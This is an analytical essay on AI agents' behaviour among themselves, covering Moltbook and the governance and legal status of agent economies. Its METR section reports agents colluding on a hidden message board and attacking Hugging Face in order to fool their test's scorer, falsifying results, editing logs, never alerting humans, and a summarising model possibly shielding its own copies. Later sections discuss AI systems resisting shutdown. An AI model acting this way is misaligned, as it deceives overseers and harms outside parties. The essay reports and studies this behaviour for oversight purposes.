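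An agent's timing can be irregular even when no person has stepped in. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts at random on one waking in five, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of about 0.9, close to Li's threshold for human influence. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of six AI agents that browse the web, found that the timing of their requests depended heavily on the design of the software and could shift with the task. ChatGPT's agent sent requests in short bursts separated by long pauses. The study measured requests within one session, not forum posts.

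Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence either. An owner can write "promote Marxism" in the personality file and leave the agent to post on schedule for weeks.

Li's main check on the method used an outage that followed the security breach. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours around 1 February, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This fits Li's interpretation, because owners who often prompted their agents would have noticed the outage sooner. It shows that these owners were paying attention, but doesn't show that they dictated any posts.

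An outage can also distort the measure. An account with twelve posts, all four hours apart except for one gap of 44 hours, has a coefficient of about 1.5. It would count as human-influenced unless the analysis left out that gap.

Li also looked for signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language, and found no significant relationship with timing. Li concludes that text and timing capture different kinds of influence. That may be right, but the text still doesn't confirm the classification by timing. The study gives good reason to doubt the viral stories, but its percentages are a better measure of how regularly accounts posted than of how many agents acted without human direction.

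### Real causes and real effects

Even a complete record of who wrote each post wouldn't show whether an agent's complaint was sincere. Alexander suggests asking instead whether a post has real causes and effects outside the forum. His example is an agent that says it hates its life because its human is making it work on a cryptocurrency site.

The complaint has a real cause if the agent is in fact working on such a site and is more likely to complain when the work goes badly, for instance because of many bugs. It has a real effect if the agent later avoids this kind of work. Suppose the owner tells it to make money and lets it choose between another cryptocurrency site and an online shop. If the agent is now more likely to choose the shop, Alexander thinks it is natural to say that the project annoyed it, whether or not it felt anything.

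An investigator could test this by running 100 copies of the agent on a site full of bugs and 100 on a site that works. If 40 complain in the first group and 38 in the second, the bugs make little difference, and the forum's habit of complaining is a better explanation. If the numbers are 40 and 5, the owner can learn something about the project from the complaint. To test whether the complaint affects later choices, the investigator could delete it from the memories of half the copies in the first group, then let all the copies in that group choose a new project. If only the copies that can still read the complaint avoid cryptocurrency, the complaint is influencing them, rather than the rest of their experience with the bugs.

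The same test applies to the one-day boycott of model providers that three Moltbook agents declared for 1 March. The boycott would have a real cause if the agents had suffered outages or price rises and those with the worst service were most eager to join. If an owner had typed "Organize an agent strike", the cause would be the owner's instruction, and Alexander regards such a post as mere "order execution".

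An investigator could test whether the declaration affected what the agents did by restarting copies of the three agents as they were on 28 February, keeping the discussion of the boycott in the memories of only half the copies. If 30 of 50 copies with the discussion changed models the next day, and only 1 of 50 without it, the declaration had an effect, even if the grievances behind it were invented. Alexander compares this to a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde and takes over the town, by which point it hardly matters that he was playing.

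After the first weekend, Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet". Agents founded religions and political movements but mostly abandoned them. He expected this to change as agents became able to work on longer tasks.

His test has limits. A post can have real effects because people react to it, as when a screenshot moves the price of a cryptocurrency, but we learn nothing about the agents from those effects. An agent may also show no effect because it never gets a choice. If its owner assigns every project, it can't avoid cryptocurrency sites, even if the last one went badly.

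Restarting copies requires the same model, memory and tools, but companies often replace their models. The test also starts from what agents write, so it would miss a conflict they never mention. Alexander deliberately leaves out consciousness, which is reasonable for an owner who wants to predict what an agent will do, but not for someone who wants to know whether it can suffer.

### What METR could reconstruct

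In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Many of them had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behaviour.

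The investigators' main records were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. By matching messages to transcripts, the investigators could often tell which agent had written a message, which agents had read it and what those agents did next.

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. METR asked for more, and for its third visit OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators took 100 random messages and tried to trace who wrote them. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely or certain author for another six.

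The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent checked the clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from the known times on either side. The median error was 12 seconds, but some estimates were hours off where few known times were nearby.

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their stated reasons. An agent could have more than one reason.

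| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The models classified about 60 agents as mainly interested in the scoring program, and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or earlier attempts. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and it found the two motives hard to tell apart.

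The agents often knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

METR's evidence also bears on whether the agents formed a coalition. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others used agreed signals to pause or veto work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. When one of them hesitated, another pressed it to keep its commitment, and it apparently gave in. Such pressure can hold members to a shared plan, though here it relied on persuasion, and METR describes no penalty for refusing.

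Some uncertainty remained because the transcripts left out just under 10 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The conclusions about motives also rest on what the agents wrote. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, so METR could not query it. The investigators therefore could not test whether copies would still join if given a solvable task or told how the scorer worked. That test would have been a much stronger test of motive than reading the agents' reasoning.

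The investigation also does not explain where the behaviour came from. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded training from the investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, work that could take weeks or months.

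OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. It also admits taking care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings.

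### Choosing words for what agents do

Once investigators know what happened, they still have to describe it. Agents learn to write from human text, so they describe their own situation in human words. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that an agent sent to Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment full of science-fiction ideas about AI. According to Platformer, Claude models tend to drift into discussing consciousness when they talk to one another. Even a post that no human prompted can therefore give readers little information about the agent's circumstances.

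Even ordinary words can mean something different when agents use them. Xu and colleagues found that "people" on Moltbook often refers to other agents. They left out sentences that had no other term for humans, to avoid mistaking remarks about agents for opinions about humans.

Words from working life need similar care.

| Word | What it suggests about people | What to check about agents |
|---|---|---|
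| Strike | They give up income to win better terms | Whether better terms would end the refusal, and who bears the loss |
| Wage | They live on the money and choose how to spend it | Who owns the credits and decides how to use them |
| Union | Separate people have chosen to join | Whether the members can disagree, or are copies following one instruction |

The July agents wrote of "sacrifice" when they risked their own tasks for the group, and METR describes their reasoning as altruistic. These words partly fit, because the agents gave up a possible benefit to help others. But one agent reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero", since it believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway. Readers who take "sacrifice" to mean a great loss will overestimate what that agent thought it was giving up.

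Avoiding words for human behavior can be just as misleading. An engineer could have accurately described the July messages as unexpected files on a server, but that description would have left out that hundreds of agents were dividing up work against their instructions.

A report can avoid both mistakes by giving the facts before the label. For example, it could say, "For six days, 500 agents turned down every task that paid less than 40 credits, and their owners had not told them to." Readers can then decide whether "strike" is the right word.

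### AI summaries and who would read them

Few people will read 70,000 messages, so most accounts of what agents do among themselves will depend on AI summaries. METR's account depended on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis for its investigators. METR says that it could not have studied the incident in the time available without these agents, but that they were often unreliable.

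One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis, also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make the deception clear. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR could not rule out that the model was deliberately protecting them, though METR found no specific case of this.

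A reader can check such summaries by picking claims at random and comparing them with the original messages. If 60 claims all turn out to be correct, the true error rate is probably below 5 per cent. But this doesn't reveal what the summary left out, and reading random messages is likely to reveal only common omissions. If 10 of the 70,000 messages were crucial, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 13 per cent chance of including any of them.

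Planting messages is a better way to test whether a summary catches rare events. An auditor could add 20 invented exchanges, such as an agreement to raise prices, to a copy of the records and count how many appear in the summary. If 8 are missing, the summary may also leave out about 40% of similar real exchanges. The invented exchanges have to resemble real ones, or the test will be too easy.

A second summary from another developer's model would help if the two models make different mistakes, and would make it harder for one model to cover for its own copies. Hidden instructions would still be a risk for both. *When Agents Talk* found campaigns on Moltbook that planted such instructions in posts, and any model that summarises the forum has to read those posts.

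Different readers need different things from a summary. An owner mainly wants to know whether an agent overspent or broke its instructions, and can tolerate some false alarms. An auditor needs a link from every claim to the original message. A regulator who suspects collusion needs records from several competing firms and shouldn't rely on a summary that one of them produced.

Journalists usually have the least access and the least time. Soon after Moltbook's launch, Axios' *No humans needed* quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calling events there "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. The article warned that people had built the agents and were directing them. According to Platformer, the screenshots Karpathy was responding to turned out to be fake. A reporter can't repeat METR's work in an afternoon, but can ask for a link to the original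 post and the instructions the owner gave the agent.

### Identifiers, activity logs and privacy

Investigations would be easier if every agent had an activity log and an identifier that linked its actions to one another and to a responsible owner. The log could record the time of each action, the model version and the source of the instruction, whether a person, a stored file or another agent. Investigators would then not have to guess from the timing of posts whether a person was involved.

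When agents carry no identifiers, investigators can look for technical traces. *Whose Agent Are You?* compares agents by their network signals, browser use and timing. These traces may reveal which product someone is using, but not who gave it instructions.

The July agents also ran into the identity problem. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, which let others check their signatures, and METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. Signatures could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but nothing showed who had created the key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

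An identifier for commercial use would therefore need protection against theft and someone trustworthy to confirm the agent's owner at registration. Moltbook's agents had credentials, but these were weak proof of identity once outsiders could copy them.

The log has to be kept where the agent can't edit it. In July, agents often edited the log files they could find, but this didn't affect the transcripts that METR read, because a separate system had recorded them. Even then, the log can contain false results if an agent tampers with the tools that report them, so it helps to compare it with the other party's records of the deal.

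All of this reduces privacy. When agents haggle over a bicycle for two people, they may record both people's budgets and why one of them needs the money. A delivery company's requests for forecasts could reveal its routes to a competitor. A leak might resemble the one at Moltbook, where an exposed database contained 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some of the messages included keys to OpenAI accounts.

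Owners could keep the full logs themselves and publish only a hash of each entry, which would expose any later change. But a hash can't restore a log the owner has deleted. An outside custodian could keep a copy, which would protect the evidence but add another place it could leak from.

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, sellers can combine their records and build a profile of its owner. Using a different identifier in each marketplace prevents this, but it also lets one owner pass for many independent customers. A registry could record which identifiers belong to the same owner, publish only the number of owners, and reveal an owner's name in a dispute. But anyone who broke into the registry could connect all of an owner's agents.

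## Whether agents' dealings can stay outside human political institutions

A registry that links agents to their owners works only if some authority can make the owners register. Some designers of agent economies hope to do without such an authority, because they expect agents to deal with one another outside human institutions. "Outside" can mean four things.

| Meaning of "outside" | How to test it |
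|---|---|
| Unseen | Can officials find out that the dealings happened and who was behind them? |
| Unregulated | Does any law restrict the dealings or make someone answer for them? |
| Self-governing | Do the participants make and enforce their own rules? |
| Without political effect | Would governments and voters behave the same way if the dealings stopped? |

An agent economy can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. Anyone can look up x402 payments on a public ledger, but as of July 2026 US regulators had proposed no rules on liability for agents' purchases. Outsiders don't see what sub-agents inside a bank pass to one another, but banking law covers the result. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran a message board by their own conventions, and their developers hadn't noticed it. Laws against breaking into computers already existed, though they are poorly suited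 to a break-in that no person ordered.

The general law of contract, fraud, tax and property applies to the people and firms behind the agents, even if nobody has written rules specifically for the market in which the agents trade. People often call a market "unregulated" when it only lacks such specific rules.

### The argument for separateness

Lawyers use the term private ordering for rules and enforcement that a group runs for itself, without state courts. An argument that agents could live entirely by private ordering would go like this:

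1. Agents can make contracts and payments without courts or banks.
2. They can enforce their deals through reputation and code.
3. Their dealings harm nobody outside the group.
4. Human institutions therefore have neither the means nor a reason to intervene.

Minghui Xu, who proposed the escrow contracts described earlier, comes close to accepting the first two premises. He wants to "decouple" agents from human infrastructure so that they become economic peers of people. He doesn't draw the conclusion and discusses regulation as an open problem.

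Even if the first two premises are true, they don't show that governments lack the means to intervene. Two neighbours can settle an argument about a fence without a judge, but a judge can still order one of them to take it down. The argument would also have to show that governments can't reach anything the agents depend on.

### What agents depend on

An agent can join a blockchain without government-issued identification. It generates a pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one secret, and can then receive money and sign transactions. Xu proposes that agents also use a blockchain to buy the computing power and electricity they run on. Owners of processors would list their spare capacity and prices, agents would bid for it, and electricity would be paid for through smart meters. An agent that earned enough could keep itself running without using a person's bank account.

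This design removes the bank, but somebody still owns the processors and the building they stand in. That owner has an address, a tax bill and a connection to the grid, so a government can order the owner to stop serving an agent. Agents can't do anything without computing power, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, regard this dependence as the law's best means of controlling an agent.

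Governments can also restrict agents' payments. Nearly all x402 sellers ask for USDC, and Circle, the company that issues it, can freeze the coins at any address. It did so in August 2022 to addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned. An agent could hold a currency that no company can freeze, such as ether, but its suppliers need ordinary money for wages and taxes, so somebody has to exchange the ether for ordinary money.

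Suppose an agent has earned $20,000 and its owner goes bankrupt. The agent can't own property, so the creditors will claim the money as the owner's, but they may not be able to collect it. Xu proposes running agents inside protected hardware that keeps their secret keys hidden from everyone else. If only the agent can sign for the money, a court can have the machine switched off but can't recover the money.

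A ruling on Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from, gives some support to the idea that agents' dealings can stay outside human political institutions. In November 2024, a US appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the program's unchangeable code, because code that nobody can own or control is not property. But thousands of computers around the world run that code as part of running Ethereum. A language model is much too large to run that way and needs specialised processors, which are easier to find and switch off.

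### Reputation without a fixed identity

Xu accepts that nobody can shame or imprison an agent. In his design, each job an agent completes adds to its score on the blockchain, and it can pledge that score as security for a loan. If it defaults, other agents can attach a signed record of the misconduct to its identity.

A reputation score deters an agent from cheating only when cheating would gain it less than the future profit it would lose. Suppose an agent expects its reputation to earn it another $200 in profit. A customer can reasonably trust it with a $50 job. If the customer pays $5,000 in advance, the agent does better by keeping the money and replacing its identity with a new set of keys, which costs nothing. New agents will therefore find it hard to get any business without a deposit or a sponsor, and the sponsor will usually be a person or a firm.

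Operators can also fake scores that count completed payments by paying their own wallets at almost no cost, as some have done on Base. Escrow code avoids the need for trust only where code can check the result.

### People who never joined

Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030. A man's AI assistant offers to speed up his home internet, and he taps "Yes". The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models and an online mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and the rest, including the man's assistant, insist that they stayed within his settings. The mapping service says it only passed on data that users had supplied.

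Each agent in this story delivered what it had promised the others, so each might have earned a higher score. The contractor couldn't score them because it wasn't a customer. Private ordering protects members from one another but gives them little reason to look after anybody else. Hugging Face was in the contractor's position in July, and so is a household whose electricity bill rises because agents are bargaining in a nearby data centre.

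Sealing the agent economy off completely might save the third premise, but nobody would pay to run a sealed economy because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, it would be useless. As soon as the economy sells something to people, governments can regulate the seller, the payment and the delivery. A government may still fail to act when the owner and the data centre are both abroad, or when the sums are too small to bother with. The 30-cent forecast is outside the courts in this practical sense, as are many small debts between people.

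### Cyberspace and the diamond trade

In February 1996, John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* to protest a new US law that restricted indecent material online. He told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and that their concepts of property and identity didn't apply there, because they were based on matter and cyberspace had none. He said its inhabitants would form their own social contract.

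The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu replied ten years later in *Who Controls the Internet?* They showed that governments rarely needed to pursue users abroad, because they could pressure local intermediaries such as internet providers and payment companies. One of their main cases began in 2000, when a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it couldn't tell which users were in France, but experts told the court that it could identify most of them. Yahoo, which had a French subsidiary with assets to lose, soon removed the items from its auctions altogether.

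Barlow was defending speech by people, who could claim constitutional rights, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down much of the law he had attacked. Agents have no such rights of their own. They also depend more heavily on intermediaries than Barlow's readers did, since an agent stops running when it is cut off from its processor, while a person can live without the internet.

Diamond dealers in New York have come much closer to governing themselves. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described their system in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Dealers often make large sales on an oral agreement and a handshake. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club must take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, and the club can fine or expel a member who goes to court first. The arbitrators keep a case secret as long as the loser pays. If he doesn't, the club posts his name, and diamond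 exchanges in other countries post it too, which can end his career.

The system works because a dealer can't easily come back under another name. Many dealers, and often their families, have known one another for years. Members also sign an agreement to arbitrate, and New York courts will enforce an award if the club's own pressure fails. The club therefore governs itself, but it is still visible and regulated.

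Agents could copy the arbitration and the public blacklist fairly easily, but they lack the dealer's single lasting identity. The usual ways to provide one are a large deposit or a registered owner.

### Two organisations run by code

The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016, investors put in ether worth about $150 million and were to vote on how to spend it. The fund's terms said that the code, not any description of it, was the binding agreement.

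On 17 June 2016, someone exploited a fault in the code of The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. When an investor withdrew money, the code paid out before it reduced the investor's balance. The attacker's program requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment, so the code kept paying against the old balance. About 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, moved to an account from which nobody could withdraw it for several weeks.

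If the code was the agreement, the attacker had arguably broken no rule. Most of Ethereum's users didn't accept this. On 20 July, they switched to a new version of the ledger (a fork) that moved the money to a contract from which investors could get refunds. A minority refused, on the principle that code is law, and kept using the old version as Ethereum Classic. A year later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that The DAO's tokens had been securities, so US securities law had applied to them.

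No court ordered the Ethereum fork that reversed the theft, and in that respect the episode supports the claim that a group can govern itself. But the group did so by arguing, voting and splitting, which is politics on a small scale, and the people who ran Ethereum's computers made the final choice. To reverse a theft in the same way, agents would have to persuade people to install different software.

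The founders of bZx, a trading platform, relied more directly on decentralisation. Their platform let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrencies, a service for which US law requires registration. In 2021, they handed control to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run the platform. According to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the founders told users that this would put it beyond regulators' reach.

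The CFTC sued the DAO itself and delivered the papers through the help box on its website and a post in its online forum. In June 2023, a federal judge in California held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association and a "person" under the commodities law. He fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. The founders had already agreed to pay $250,000.

The judge ruled by default because nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the decision is a weak guide to a contested case. The case also concerned human token holders. If agents held the tokens and voted, a court would probably look for the agents' owners, and it might find hundreds of them in different countries or none at all. Still, the court treated the DAO as a party it could fine, even though the founders had set it up partly to be outside the law.

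### When the state needs its citizens less

Agents' dealings may also change governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

People influence a state openly by voting. They also influence it because it depends on them for taxes from their work and for soldiers and police who are willing to follow orders. A government that treats its people badly enough risks losing both. If AI systems supply the money and do the policing, elections may continue while this second kind of influence fades.

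Take a country that raises $100 billion a year in tax, before and after AI systems have taken over most work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from people's work | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| Tax from AI output | $5 billion | $65 billion |
| Other tax | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Yearly loss if a tenth of people's work stops | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly loss if a tenth of AI output moves abroad | $0.5 billion | $6.5 billion |

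Suppose residents and an AI company both want the same limited supply of electricity. The residents threaten to strike and the company threatens to leave. Before the change, the government would have lost far more revenue from the strike, but afterwards it would lose more from the company's departure. Every resident still has a vote, and the budget hasn't shrunk, but ministers now risk losing more revenue if they side with the residents.

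Trade among agents matters here only if it becomes large and taxable. Today's x402 payments are far too small to influence any treasury. An agent economy sealed off from the human one would have no influence either, because it would pay no tax.

### What the critics reply

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, compares such a country to a rentier state, which lives on oil income and so has less reason to look after its people. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, so those two countries are better evidence of lost political influence than of poverty. Norway has remained a democracy with a great deal of oil, but it was already one when it found the oil. The comparison therefore gives more reason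 to worry about countries with weak institutions than about established democracies.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, disputes the economic part of the argument. It argues that people may stop earning wages but will still own the capital, so they will receive the income from AI. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent and distribute the revenue. Competition doesn't obviously push towards AI systems that own things either, since an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profit.

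The post accepts that states would have less reason to serve ordinary citizens. It expects power to end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, and gives no good reason to think they would lose control too if their AI systems do what they want. It offers a rough guess that a future in which people solve the technical problem of making AI do what they want, but everyone still loses control, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

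This is little comfort to someone who owns no capital. If the government replaces her wages with a payment funded by taxes on AI, she depends on the government more at a time when it needs her less. If the payment is cut, she can't make up the loss by earning, as a worker who loses her savings can. The dispute is mainly about what happens to the few people at the top. They might not keep control, because officials may come to approve whatever an institution's AI systems recommend, as constitutional monarchs sign the laws that parliament sends them. But they might also notice and resist, since kings noticed that they were losing power and several fought wars over it.

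A slow process does leave time to respond, as the post also suggests, but in the tax example people have less to bargain with each year they wait.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection to Kulveit and colleagues' account. In it, he argues, each change reinforces the next and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which is unlike most of history. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. They may therefore organise against AI long before it has taken their jobs. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt change in society caused by the mere expectation of very advanced AI.

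That is a good reason not to treat the tax example as a forecast of who would win. Opposition has often succeeded through strikes, which lose force when employers can do without workers.

Tax on the AI income may also never reach the treasury. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines which taxes can still capture the profits when the owners of AI technology are abroad, and makes the foreign-owned share a central part of its model. In the example, if foreign owners moved 70 per cent of the taxable AI income abroad, tax from AI would fall from $65 billion to $19.5 billion. Taxes on people's work would then provide about 37 per cent of revenue instead of 20 per cent, so the government would depend more on its citizens, but it would have only $54.5 billion to spend on them.

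### Four responses

Suppose an agent with $5,000 in its wallet damages a clinic's network and causes $200,000 in losses. The responses people have proposed would leave the clinic in quite different positions.

| Response | What the clinic could do |
|---|---|
| Insulate the agent economy | Nothing new, because limits on converting money don't protect other people's computers |
| Register agents and make owners liable | Trace the agent to its owner, claim the registered funds and perhaps the owner's other assets |
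| Give AI systems legal rights | Sue the agent itself for its $5,000, if it also has legal duties |
| Deny AI systems personhood | Sue the owner, operator or developer, if it can identify one and show that the law makes them liable |

Insulating the agent economy from the human one with a separate currency and conversion limits could slow a crisis before anyone has worked out which agent caused it, though this is still only a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Insulation would also keep the agent economy from becoming a large source of tax, which would limit its influence on the state. But Tomašev and colleagues add that insulation depends on what share of economic activity passes through the agent economy. If most business moved there, shops and employers would need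 daily access to it, so a barrier would do the most damage when the risks to people were greatest.

**Registration with owner liability.** Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its owner would give a secret key to a managing AI, which could issue narrower permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to view network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the permission without checking which agent was using it. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would count as the company's act, so the company couldn't blame a rogue sub-agent.

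This would save the clinic from searching through many programs that may no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to behave better than unregistered agents. An AI manager that needs the company's money for its goals has a reason to avoid fines and choose its sub-agents carefully, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. This prediction comes from economic theory and assumes that the managers pursue stable goals.

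The scheme's weak point is that there may be too little money to cover the harm. Like shareholders, the owners would normally lose only what they had put in, so the clinic would collect $5,000 and be $195,000 short. Arbel and colleagues favour this limit because it would encourage people to register, and because punishing owners achieves little when they couldn't have prevented the harm. Courts can already hold owners liable if they give a company too little money for its risks, and Arbel and colleagues want them to do so readily. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would address the shortfall more directly. An owner who means to cause harm wouldn't register, so the scheme would need banks and computing providers to turn unregistered agents away.

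No US state has created A-corps. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human, so an AI system can run a corporation there only if people remain in charge.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can. They have in mind future systems that match people at most work and have their own goals, not today's shopping agents.

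Their reason is human safety. An owner who discovers that a system has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system can expect this and resist. In an example with invented numbers, each side gets 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down.

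Now suppose the two sides can make enforceable contracts. People might provide computing power in return for a cancer treatment, for example. If the gains from years of trade raise the value of peace to 10 for each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner, because attacking yields only 4. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be shut down would work less well, because it helps one side only at the other's expense, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it for ever.

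With these payoffs, attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so peace depends on each side trusting the other to stay peaceful. It also depends on trade remaining valuable. If people had so little to offer that trade raised the AI system's payoff from peace only to 3.5, the system would again do better by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein answer that people could keep a comparative advantage even if AI systems were better at everything. Suppose an AI system can inspect a bridge in six minutes, but its computing time is worth $1,000 an hour in drug research. Doing the inspection would cost it $100 in lost research, so it gains by paying a person $50 to do it instead. But if cheap new processors brought the value of its time down to $20 an hour, the inspection would cost it only $2, and it would do the work itself. Comparative advantage gives both sides some reason to trade, but it doesn't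 ensure that the gains are large enough for people to live on or to keep the peace.

Legal rights for AI agents might prevent a violent conflict, but they could also speed up the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their proposed remedies include restricting AI ownership of assets, because a system that can keep what it earns can build up wealth and use it to gain political influence. The Alignment Forum post also lists AI property rights as one of the few ways people could lose their hold on the economy.

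**Laws against AI personhood.** Several US states have moved in the opposite direction by banning AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (1 September 2026) lists four: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022.

Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in late June. It also reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March. These margins offer some support for Jedlička's view that people will react to AI before its largest effects arrive.

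The early laws mentioned AI almost in passing. Idaho's, for example, denied personhood to AI along with animals and features of the environment. Newer bills are more specific. One Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would declare all AI systems non-sentient and bar them from being anyone's spouse, according to its summary.

Supporters worry most about responsibility. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports the concern that companies could use AI personhood to avoid blame for what their systems do. In the clinic's case, a developer could say that the agent was a separate person and leave the clinic to collect $5,000 from it. A ban rules out that defence, but the clinic may still have to prove that a person or firm was at fault to recover the money.

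AI Frontiers objects that the bans are too broad. AI systems already had no legal personality in these states, so the main effect is to stop judges from recognising it later. The bans rule out voting and marriage, which a legislature could prohibit separately, but they also rule out a narrow legal status designed only to hold an agent's money for the people it harms. Some bills try to settle by vote whether machines can be conscious, which is a scientific and philosophical question. Legislatures can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in arguing that they close the question permanently. Repeal may still be difficult, because few politicians may want to campaign for the rights of machines.

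The bans may also miss the arrangement most likely to be tried first, in which AI systems run a corporation. A corporation is already a legal person, and according to AI Frontiers, the bans don't address whether AI systems without that status may run one. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that "electronic person" status might one day suit the most advanced robots, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 created no such status.
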